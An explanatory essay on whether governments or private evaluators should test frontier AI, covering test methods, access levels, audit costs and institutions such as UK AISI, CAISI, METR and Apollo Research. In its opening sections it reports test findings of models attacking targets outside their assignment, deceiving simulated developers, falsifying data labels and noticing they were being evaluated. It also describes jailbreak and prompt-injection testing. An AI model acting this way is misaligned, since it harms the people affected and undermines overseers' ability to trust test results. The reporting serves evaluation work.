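# Should governments or private evaluators test frontier AI systems?

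## What testing a frontier AI system involves, and who does it

A frontier AI system is among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Its developer tests it for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release, and often afterwards. Many developers also let outsiders test their systems, including public bodies, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISI), and private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much of this testing governments should do with their own staff. Some hold that public bodies pay too little, move too slowly and are too close to politics to do it well. Others reply that a state must test for the most serious risks itself, or at least oversee the private organisations that do.

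### One model's tests

"Testing" covers several kinds of work, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through most of them. The main record of this testing is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is a report that a developer publishes on a model's properties and risks. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. With the right tools, a model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

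Findings of that sort come from capability tests, which measure what a system can do. For hacking, testers often use a "capture the flag" exercise, in which they hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a target computer system and the model has to break in to retrieve it. A program can then score the result. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI's account of its first year, describes other methods. The institute's staff put large sets of questions to a model and had another AI model grade the answers against experts' marking schemes. They asked specialists to probe models freely, and ran studies comparing people who had a model's help with people who had only existing tools, such as internet search.

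All these methods can underestimate what a model can do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw the ability out, and better prompts, extra training or added software tools can raise its score. A capability test result is therefore a lower bound. UK AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could.

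Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do without being told to. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of capture-the-flag exercises, and added a decoy flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which a model could reach only by attacking something outside its assignment. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on these decoys in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

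UK AISI tested for much the same problem in a different situation. It placed Astra in a very hard simulated hacking exercise where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as offering harmful code to simulated open-source projects or inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500. These results are compatible with the zero on the decoy test, because what testers find depends heavily on the situations they think to build. OpenAI itself cautions that the zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

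Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections withstand attack. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, automated attackers adapt to the model's replies, and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a fixed number of attempts. Gray Swan, a private company, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. Across 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

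Evaluators need documents, logs and interviews with staff to review the company's practices, because they can't confirm those practices by questioning the model. OpenAI reports, for example, that it encrypted the saved copies of Astra, monitored all internal use in which the model operates tools, and paused work that did not comply with the new rules. Outsiders seldom get the access needed to check such claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture when they wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with 48 authors, some of them from METR and Apollo Research.

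### How much the tester can see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Each of the first three includes the one above it, and the fourth is separate.

| Access | What the tester has | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Which abilities and behaviours turn up under questioning |
| Grey-box | Some of the workings, such as the model's written reasoning or the probabilities behind its words | Whether the model suspects a test or is holding back |
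| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and its full internal activity | Whether it has abilities that its answers do not reveal |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documents, logs, versions without safeguards, permission to retrain the model | Whether the developer's account is true, and what the model could do if safeguards failed |

Apollo Research's work on Astra shows how even one step down this table can lead a tester to a more cautious and better-founded conclusion. OpenAI gave Apollo three days, and for two of them Apollo had fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That result might have reassured a black-box tester. But Apollo could read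 Astra's reasoning, which mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore declined to treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, in either direction.

Testers need versions without safeguards because a model's refusal to write an attack program doesn't show whether it could write one. Developers frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. Most private evaluators get much less access. Brundage and colleagues reported that in January 2026 the majority had only black-box access, and white-box access was very rare. Companies have reason to be cautious, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model without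 any of the developer's protections. To address this risk, the proposal would have auditors work on company premises or on secured devices.

Time limits what a tester can conclude as much as access does. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing dates for several of Anthropic's Claude models. UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following February. In its early account, UK AISI allowed one to two weeks, including checking and writing up, for its lightest tier of testing, which is fully automated. The deepest tier, with full expert probing and sometimes studies of human users, needed several weeks. Faster software speeds up the automated tests but does little to shorten a study with human volunteers.

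### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. In an audit, which is broader, the auditor examines whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard, and may use evaluations as part of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a company's financial statements, which the company prepares and somebody else checks.

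Even a sound evaluation can mislead. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, so a tester may find the public product well controlled while a riskier version runs inside the company. The company may also change a filter or connect a new tool a week after the test, so the result no longer describes the system in use.

Their proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of four levels, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system and accepts most of what the company says without checking it, at a cost of perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, which takes months and costs $1 million or more, the auditor has grey-box access, interviews staff and re-runs some of the company's own tests. The two highest levels cost several million dollars a year and aim to catch deliberate deception. All these cost figures are loose estimates.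 The proposal, as of January 2026, rated the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, and it counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. UK AISI had earlier judged the science too young for any outside tester to certify a system as safe.

### Who does the testing

Developers' own teams have the deepest access, the most computing power and the most time. But the company that pays them also decides when to release the system. Brundage and colleagues note that this can put safety staff under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early.

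UK AISI is a public evaluator, meaning a government body that tests AI systems with its own staff. Taxpayers fund it, and it gets models before release only if their developers agree. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic refused to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) is the federally funded American public evaluator. It too relies on voluntary agreements, which allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had no permanent legal standing at that time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

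The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator that could also test models. It enforces the European Union's AI Act on general-purpose models, and the Act lets it demand access to a model for evaluation, whereas UK AISI and CAISI need the developer's agreement.

Private evaluators are non-government organisations, for profit or not, that evaluate or audit AI systems they did not build. Most specialise in particular risks or types of test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists METR for automated AI research, self-replication and sabotage, and Apollo Research for covert and deceptive behaviour. SecureBio covers biological risks, Pattern Labs covers hacking, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI test safeguards by attacking them. Evaluators get access through individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the developer has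 a large say over timing, scope and publication. Their funding comes from donors or fees, and the developer being tested sometimes pays the fee.

### From 2023 to December 2026

The British and American governments each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the British one began testing that November. The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. The British institute replaced "safety" in its name with "security" in February 2025, and the American one dropped the word when it became CAISI that June. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across models, drew on two years of tests.

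On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought all the leading American developers into voluntary testing. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that AI agents had breached companies only weeks earlier. The framework's text was not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Anthropic's refusal to UK AISI became public in September. In December 2026 pre-release testing by CAISI or UK AISI still depended on the developer's consent.

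### Four tasks inside one word

People who argue over who should "test" frontier AI often have different jobs in mind. The word can refer to at least four: designing a test, running it, judging the result, and deciding what to do about it.

The test's designer chooses which danger to look for, what situation to build and what result would count as alarming. Whoever runs the test needs the model, computing power, skilled staff and a secure place to work. Security matters because AI agents can act outside the test. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, UK AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

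Different bodies can do these first two tasks, and public bodies already divide them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control of the computing power, data, money and model access needed to run it. They studied joint exercises among ten members of an international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. The EU AI Office appears in the opposite role, running tests that others had designed.

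Judging means interpreting a result, such as whether a score shows a dangerous ability or whether a low rate of misbehaviour is reassuring. Deciding means acting on that judgement, by releasing the model, delaying it, adding protections or, for a government, intervening. At present the developer usually does both. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held that view "with some uncertainty" and decided to release the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous version. METR's outside testing concerned a different part of the assessment, the automation of AI research, where its findings were consistent with Anthropic's.

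A government can either perform each task with its own staff or supervise private evaluators through a public oversight body that sets rules for them, inspects their work and can discipline them. The dispute over whether governments or private evaluators should test frontier AI systems is therefore about which of the four tasks a government should perform and which it should only supervise.

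## The case that governments are badly placed to do the testing

People who doubt that governments should test frontier AI rarely want to exclude them from all four tasks. They mostly want private evaluators to run the tests, and often to design them too, but accept that a government may act on the results. Brundage and colleagues argue for this division of labour in general. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued for it for the United States in his September 2026 essay *Send them in*.

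Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier systems change quickly and that examining them takes deep specialist skill and, often, long access to a company's confidential models, data and internal processes. Most governments have lasting trouble building up and keeping enough experts, adapting to new kinds of model and matching the pace of private companies. Governments have the same trouble in other fields, but the speed and complexity of AI make it worse. Brundage and colleagues also give a reason for private auditing that would hold even if a state were very capable. Governments will shape AI anyway through regulation, enforcement and national security policy, so leaving the auditing to private bodies spreads power among institutions with different incentives and ways of failing.

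Brundage and colleagues credit UK AISI and CAISI with valuable testing and argue only against relying "primarily" on governments. They want public authorities to set minimum standards, accredit or supervise auditors, and penalise negligent ones. They call this arrangement "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen".

Beyond tests before release, Leicht wants the US government to send private evaluators into AI companies after incidents, and to keep some there permanently to read logs and internal messages and to question executives. Dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training run, may come long before there is a product to test. Leicht gives four reasons for using private evaluators: the government lacks the talent, its agencies are fighting over who runs AI policy, the evaluators already know the companies, and officials would be too intrusive.

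### Pay

Leicht argues that private evaluators are at the leading edge of their field and can hire and grow quickly, while the government has some able people but too few. Pay is the most obvious explanation. Federal salaries follow a graded scale with a legal ceiling, so a manager who wants a particular expert can't simply outbid a company.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024) reports that federal workers with a doctorate or professional degree earned about 29% less in wages than private-sector workers with similar occupations, experience and other measurable traits. Including benefits, they received about 22% less. Federal workers with only a bachelor's degree also earned lower wages, but better benefits more than made up the difference. Federal pay is therefore least competitive for the highly educated specialists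 that testing needs.

The pay gap is wider in AI. ARI's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* compares a federal starting salary of $55,000 for AI and data science work with $145,000 at a mid-tier technology firm. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), top researchers can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal pay is capped at six figures.

Some of the pay gap is the result of political choices. The Congressional Budget Office found that federal pay had fallen further behind private pay since 2011–2015, mainly because lawmakers enacted raises smaller than private wage growth. The government can also choose to pay more. Its Tech Force programme pays early-career technologists $150,000 to $200,000, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026), by placing them near the top of the grade scale. Even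 the lower figure is higher than the private salary in ARI's comparison.

OPM, the federal personnel office, has a still larger exception available. OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026) explains that a 1990 law lets agencies pay up to $253,100 for critical posts, and lets the president approve more in rare cases. In 2026 President Trump approved up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts. No earlier administration had sought such approval. These posts are for investment programmes in areas such as critical minerals, not AI testing, but the law applies generally to posts critical to an agency's mission, so a president could probably use it to pay 50 model testers $400,000 each.

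No likely reform would let a civil servant earn $10 million a year, so part of the pay gap with AI companies is inherent in government. This matters less because non-profit evaluators can't usually match those companies either. The Institute for Law & AI notes that people at non-profit research organisations expect lower pay on average and tend to care about the public interest. A public evaluator can recruit from the same people. Even Dean Ball, a policy analyst who favours private governance of AI, declined to list hiring among the problems peculiar to government in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He thought pay scales and slow hiring might well make recruitment harder for the state, but noted that the British and American institutes had by most accounts hired well.

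### Hiring, clearances and contracts

Even well-paid government posts take time to fill. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* put the average federal hire at 101 days in the 2024 fiscal year and set a target of 80. At the 2024 pace, an agency that started hiring when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would have filled the post after Claude Opus 4.6 was released.

Security clearances make the wait longer. The Institute for Law & AI found that a "Secret" clearance usually takes several months, and a "Top Secret" clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, which excludes a significant share of the AI experts working in the country. Conflict-of-interest rules may also require recruits to sell their shares in an AI company, which is unattractive to people whose wealth is mostly in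 those shares. If an agency buys outside help instead, choosing a vendor can take up to two years.

Some of this delay is unavoidable in an honest and secure civil service. Nextgov/FCW traces part of the hiring procedure to the effort to replace political patronage with hiring on merit. A government that dropped those rules could hire testers faster, but it could also give the jobs to political allies. Clearances are slow partly because investigators interview an applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and a government that shares weapons secrets with its testers will want some check of that kind.

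The Trump administration's own cuts also deepened the American shortage of 2026. In 2025 the administration pushed almost 20,000 technology employees out of their federal jobs, and late that year it launched Tech Force to recruit 1,000 new ones. By May 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported, the programme had made 180 to 200 hires, and 10 of them had started work. The newcomers arrived so slowly because federal hiring is what Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, called a "heavyweight process".

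Private testing avoids only some of these obstacles. A contractor's staff need the same clearances as officials to see classified information. When a government pays for the tests, its procurement rules apply, although an agency can save time by signing contracts in advance. Those rules don't apply if the developer hires the evaluator, but then the evaluator is working for the company whose system it tests.

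The Institute for Law & AI studied emergencies, in which a government needs outside experts within days or weeks. Although this is harder than staffing a permanent team, the institute judged none of the main barriers intractable. Mahmood (2026) took a similar view of ordinary recruitment in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Mahmood blamed pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules for making the government uncompetitive, and asked Congress to create a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists.

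Better hiring rules would not resolve two of Ball's objections. The first is that government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and an overseer of advanced AI will need to use advanced AI. The second is that Congress may underfund an agency even when both parties support its work. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. It had bipartisan backing but was short of funds and ran on outdated computer systems. Neither problem is inevitable, since legislatures choose what to fund, but Ball argues that they underfund agencies often enough for a planner to expect it, and that philanthropists, by contrast, have shown ample interest in paying for AI governance.

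### Rival agencies

Leicht's second reason is that government testers can lose their influence when another department takes over AI policy, whereas private evaluators can work for whichever department is in charge. Several parts of the US government want to run AI policy, including the White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. If Commerce builds a good team of testers and the Treasury then wins control of AI policy, the team loses its influence. Moving the team to the Treasury may not work, because a department that has just lost authority will be reluctant to give up its experts too.

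Events have mostly supported this view. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the White House implemented a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A presidential task force followed in the autumn. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described it as an attempt to reconcile factions that wanted some oversight with others that feared oversight would slow companies down. Kupor, its co-chair, suggested that the task force might end up dividing AI regulation among several agencies. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally.

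Large governments tend to have such contests, and elections reopen them by changing who is in charge. New teams are especially vulnerable. Ball described one near miss in *On the US AI Safety Institute* (Hyperdimensional, March 2025). On the first day of Trump's second term, OPM sent agencies a memo suggesting that they consider firing "probationary" employees, who include recent hires and are much easier to dismiss. Nearly all the institute's staff were probationary because the institute was so new. OPM later added a paragraph saying it was not ordering dismissals, and the institute survived.

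The civil service has long had probation periods, but using them to cut staff was one administration's decision. Congress could also better protect a testing body by passing a law that gave CAISI a fixed home, duties and a budget, which would leave officials less to fight over. Leicht would prefer legislation too, but expected none in time.

### Getting on with the companies

The third reason is that evaluators such as METR already have working relationships with AI developers. They know the people and the slang, so they can tell a joke from a warning. Leicht imagines officials from the National Security Agency joining a safety team's chat channel, and the team going quiet. In Ball's view, a company will also hesitate to share commercial secrets with a regulator that could use them against it, or with an agency whose files a regulator could obtain. Ball thinks a neutral private body can earn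 more trust, and gives as an example the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which AI companies share safety information.

Public evaluators can gain familiarity through practice. Fear of punishment is harder to remove, because punishing is a basic power of government, but it seems to matter less when the testing body itself can't regulate. CAISI can't, and developers already give it deeper access than most private evaluators get. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI and other companies spoke to administration officials about the importance of preserving CAISI's power.

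Leicht admits that evaluators who are close to a company's staff will be less willing to confront them, and expects the problem to shrink once the government makes access compulsory, since evaluators will no longer depend on an invitation and can be more adversarial. But as they become more adversarial, they will lose some of the rapport that, in Leicht's account, sets them apart from officials.

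### Would the weakness last?

If all these complaints about the present are fair, the United States should not depend on its own testers alone this winter. But it would not follow that governments will always test badly, or that a country should plan on private testing permanently.

The case against government testing depends first on the obstacles lasting as long as the need for testing. Leicht partly supports this with an argument about speed. Many people in AI companies expect their models to do a growing share of the work of building the next ones, which could widen the gap between industry and government faster than a legislature can reform the civil service. If the critical period comes soon, it hardly matters whether the state could have become competent in five years. Leicht therefore presents private evaluators as a stopgap and leaves the long run open, including the possibility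 that the government absorbs some of them. Someone who expects slower progress has less reason to give up on reform. Brundage and colleagues need stronger evidence that the obstacles will last, because they propose a lasting division of labour. In their brief passage on government, they call its difficulties persistent but offer no evidence that higher pay and faster hiring wouldn't fix them.

The case also depends on private evaluators being able to do better. Leicht praises them but warns that they are not yet an industry. METR comes closest to covering both incident investigation and work inside companies, Apollo Research is getting there, and the others have much narrower expertise. On that description, neither governments nor private evaluators have the workforce that Leicht's plan requires, so the comparison is between two workforces that somebody would have to build. Non-government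 organisations can probably grow faster because they set their own salaries and hiring procedures, but it is hard to say how much faster.

Some of the people who vouch for private evaluators have an interest in the answer. Brundage's co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, for example, work for the kind of organisation that the proposal would give work to. Scale AI, which builds and runs evaluations, calls third-party evaluators "the backbone" of a sound testing system in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026). It would have the government say which dangers to look for and interpret the findings, while firms like itself design and carry out the tests. This interest doesn't refute the argument, but claims about how quick and skilled private evaluators are should rest on evidence from somebody else.

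The premise most in need of evidence seems to be that supervising private evaluators takes much less expertise than testing does. Under American procurement policy, the Institute for Law & AI explains, agencies that use contractors for critical work must keep enough experienced staff of their own to evaluate that work and come up with alternatives. Leicht concedes that the government will need some capacity of this kind, and calls overseeing evaluators only "a bit easier" than overseeing the training of frontier models. If so, a government that can't recruit enough people to test models may also fail to recruit enough people to notice a bad test. It would then still have to solve its hiring problem, and would lose much of the benefit of outsourcing the tests.

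That risk may be growing in Washington. Curi reported in October 2026 that the administration was relying heavily on companies to police themselves. Kupor and other officials believed that outside audits reported directly to company boards would have consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional government oversight. Officials who see audits as a substitute for public oversight have little reason to build up the staff who could check the auditors.

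### Too much power in one place

The remaining objections would apply even to a government with excellent testers, and perhaps with more force. Leicht's fourth reason is that it would be too intrusive to place government officials permanently inside AI companies. Leicht compares this with the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside Chinese companies and calls the preference for people from outside government a libertarian impulse. With private evaluators, the people who can see everything a company does would be outside the government's chain of command. They could not order anything themselves, and the government would have to make a separate decision each time it wanted to act.

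The protection that layer gives would depend on the terms of the arrangement. In Leicht's plan, the White House can ask the evaluators for information or tell them to check whether a company is following the government's testing framework, and the evaluators have an official to call if they see something alarming. This might stop officials from meddling in daily business, but it would do much less to stop a government determined to learn a company's secrets, unless a law or contract limited what the evaluators could pass on. The objection is also strongest against a permanent presence, since a public evaluator that tests a model for a week or two before release intrudes far less.

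Brundage and colleagues' worry about concentrated power is likewise a good argument only against making the state the sole auditor. Removing the state as one tester among several would leave fewer institutions to catch each other's mistakes. A purely private system could also concentrate power, because so few private organisations can do the full job.

Ball develops this worry most fully, using public choice economics, which studies officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. Companies can sway a regulator that depends on them for technical knowledge. Lawyers, doctors, educators and media companies also have reasons to resist AI that competes with their work, and a central regulator gives them one place to lobby for rules that slow it down. Ball also asks why people who distrust monopolies in almost everything else accept one in regulation.

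These objections apply to a body that can permit or forbid. Lobbyists have far less to gain from influencing one that only tests and reports, and Ball accepts the distinction. In the March 2025 post, Ball called measuring the risk of catastrophic harm from AI "obviously a government function". Ball wanted the federal government to have a "robust capacity" to test what frontier systems could do in the hands of determined attackers. Most of Ball's concerns about political pressure, though not all, did not apply to the institute because it had no regulatory powers. Ball suggested that it could also publish free tools and guidelines to help private evaluators get started. Ball wrote that if the administration closed the institute, the government would have to rebuild the same ability elsewhere, and recommended keeping it and giving it more money.

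## The case that governments should test the gravest risks themselves

Defenders of public testing mostly want it for a limited set of dangers, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on vital computer systems, and would leave much of the other work to private evaluators. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) give the fullest argument for this position in *Public vs Private Bodies*, where they examined how other high-risk industries divide auditing between officials and private firms, and then asked where AI would fit.

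### Nine industries compared

Eight of the nine cases are American: safety certification of civil aircraft, approval of medical software, authorisation of radio devices, audits of listed companies' accounts, credit ratings of securities, and cybersecurity for nuclear power plants, the electricity grid and defence contractors. The ninth is the auditing of large online platforms in the European Union.

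For each industry, Stein and colleagues recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. These steps match the tasks of designing, running and judging a test. The study leaves out the fourth task, deciding what to do about the result.

They then rated each industry low, medium or high on seven factors that might explain the division of labour. They couldn't measure most of the factors directly, so they used stand-ins, some of them rough. The table gives their ratings for nuclear cybersecurity (the highest average of the nine), radio devices (tied for the lowest) and advanced AI.

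| Factor | How they estimated it | Nuclear cybersecurity | Radio devices | Advanced AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of technical standards and share still in draft | Medium | Low | Medium to high |
| Harm to third parties | UK National Risk Register | High | Low | Low to high |
| Cost of verification | How invasive the tests are | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |
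| Sensitivity of information | Government secrecy rules | High | High | Low to high |
| Market concentration | Companies' market shares | High | Low | Medium to high |
| Specialised skill | Private-sector salaries | Medium | Low | Medium to high |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results | High | Low | Medium |
| Average | Low = 1, medium = 2, high = 3 | 2.66 | 1.43 | 1.7 to 2.86 |

Two of these entries appear to be mistakes. The nuclear average leaves out one of the seven ratings, and would be 2.57 with all seven. The "high" rating for sensitive information about radio devices is based on export rules for aircraft electronics, and Stein and colleagues call this information less sensitive elsewhere in the paper. The gap between the two industries would still be wide if both entries were corrected.

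The first four factors in the table make up "criticality." Across the nine cases, public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration were higher.

### Choosing an auditor in three steps

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for choosing an auditor. The first step is to decide whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor must be independent of the company, so it must be either a public body or a private auditor appointed by one. A company may choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test follows a standard method.

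Nuclear cybersecurity is critical by this definition. An accident could be catastrophic, and auditors see restricted government information about a plant's defences. American officials therefore collect evidence alongside the plant's own staff and judge it themselves. Independence matters less for radio devices, because a faulty one can do much less damage and the technical standards are mostly settled.

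The second step is to ask who can do the work most efficiently, meaning who has the staff, skills and access for it or could build them most cheaply. The answer depends largely on the number of audits. Radio devices are so numerous and varied that no agency could test each one. The nuclear industry has few companies, so a public body can keep up even if it can't hire quickly. Public worry about nuclear accidents also helps such a body get the money to build expertise.

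In the third step, the government matches the job to a type of auditor. Public bodies are usually the most independent and have the best access to secrets, but they grow slowly. Private auditors that the state appoints can offer independence and specialist skill, but appointing them causes delay. Auditors that the company chooses can expand fastest, but they have a reason to be lenient because they want to be hired again. The company's own staff know the product best but share the company's interests.

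In the American system for radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while public bodies check the auditors. By the study's rough count, the equivalent of eight full-time officials ran it.

### Where AI would fit

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take a direct part in AI tests that concern critical risks, require grey-box or white-box access and involve sensitive information. The testing team might combine officials, government-appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors would handle most security audits, as well as governance audits, which examine matters such as a company's emergency procedures. Both kinds of audit have mature counterparts in other industries and seldom expose information that could harm the public.

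Private firms could also run standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that need only black-box access. A public body would accredit these firms, set standards for their work and penalise bad auditing. For a new model, a private firm might run the benchmarks and review the developer's procedures, while officials tested whether a version without safeguards could help someone design a pathogen.

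Stein and colleagues estimate that the public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. They based this partly on other industries, dividing the number of officials who audit each industry by its revenue and scaling the result to the American generative AI market, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The ratio for medical devices implied 100 to 200 staff, the ratio for aviation 600 to 900, and the ratio for nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. The nuclear figure deserves little weight because the researchers divided by the revenue of the small nuclear cybersecurity market, whereas for aviation they used the revenue of the commercial aircraft industry. They also concede that an industry's revenue may be a poor guide to how much auditing it needs.

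As a check, they asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people each type of audit would take. If AI proved highly critical, four types of testing would each need 10 to 100 people for a month per model. These were probing by subject experts, tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies with deep access, studies of human users, and studies of wider effects on society. Documenting a company's risk management would take only one or two people for one to four weeks. The ranges are wide because the methods were so new in early 2024.

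### What the comparison leaves open

Stein and colleagues describe who audits each industry, but they did not measure which arrangements work. Their advice assumes that an audit system works well when the auditor's strengths suit the industry's conditions. That is plausible, but we can't tell from their evidence whether nuclear plants would be less secure with private auditors. They acknowledge that political history also shaped these systems. A government may audit something because of a scandal decades ago, or because the right experts happened to work in one department.

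The stand-ins can mislead too. Stein and colleagues gave company accounts the lowest rating for harm to third parties because the UK's National Risk Register lists no accounting disaster. But they also cite Enron, the energy company whose auditors withheld information before its collapse, as a warning about private auditors.

The ratings for AI are the weakest part of the argument. They range from below the cybersecurity of defence contractors to above nuclear cybersecurity, largely because harm to third parties and sensitivity of information could each be low or high. Stein and colleagues called the scale of possible harm "debated and uncertain", and made their recommendation conditional on policymakers sharing their view of the risk. For hacking, the case for a high rating is much stronger now than in 2024. OpenAI has since placed a model at its "Critical" level, and AI agents have attacked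 real organisations during tests.

Even a high rating would not be enough to show that officials should run the tests themselves, because the first step also allows the government to appoint a private auditor. Doing so could remove much of the conflict of interest.

One reason for governments to run the tests themselves, according to Stein and colleagues, is that officials learn by testing. Private auditors who gain expertise from their access to a company may have little incentive to share it. In aviation, medical products and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies learned enough from continued access to write more standardized guidelines, and over time private auditors could take on some of the work. Leicht proposes nearly the reverse order for the United States, with private evaluators filling in until the government is ready. Which order is better depends partly on how soon the danger comes.

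### Few companies to test

Another reason to prefer officials is that so few companies build frontier systems. Khan (2026) makes this argument in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The commentary goes provision by provision through a plan for federal law that OpenAI published under the same title on 2 June 2026. OpenAI wanted CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, and private organisations certified by CAISI to assess developers periodically.

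Khan questions the plan's reliance on private assessors. The US government uses them in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud computing services, because there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves. That reason is weak when there are only about five leading AI laboratories, and Khan writes that a certified private market at this scale is "a choice, not a necessity". There are very few qualified private assessors, so somebody would have to build up a pool of them, and Khan thinks government assessment might be quicker to set up. It might also be easier to keep independent, because the company would not be paying its own assessor.

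Five companies can still create a lot of testing work, because they release new models every few months and also run versions that the public never sees. The estimates that Stein and colleagues collected give a rough idea of how much. If four types of testing each take 10 to 100 people for a month, a full round for one model takes 40 to 400 person-months. An agency with 300 testers could then complete between nine and 90 rounds a year. Ninety would probably be enough for five companies, but nine would not cover two models from each. Automation may have reduced the work since 2024, but more capable models may need harder tests. Khan accepts that the volume could grow as versions multiply, and calls a mix of public and private assessors reasonable.

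Khan's point about independence is strongest on money, because a public evaluator doesn't need the developer's fee. It may still need the developer's knowledge, though. OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop its methods with AI companies, using measurements the companies supply. Khan warns that if the companies influence what counts as a dangerous result, their preferences acquire the authority of a government judgement. Khan wants CAISI to accept industry's contributions but publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over them. Private evaluators face the same problem, but a weak test may do more harm when people take it for the government's verdict.

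### Secrets

Secrecy is a more specific reason to use government testers. Testing whether a model can help someone build an advanced biological weapon may draw on classified knowledge of how such weapons work, since the tester has to know which answers would be useful to an attacker. A report on the results can also be dangerous if it explains how to get a working attack out of the model. Test questions have to stay secret too, because a developer could otherwise train a model on them, even by accident, and make the test unreliable.

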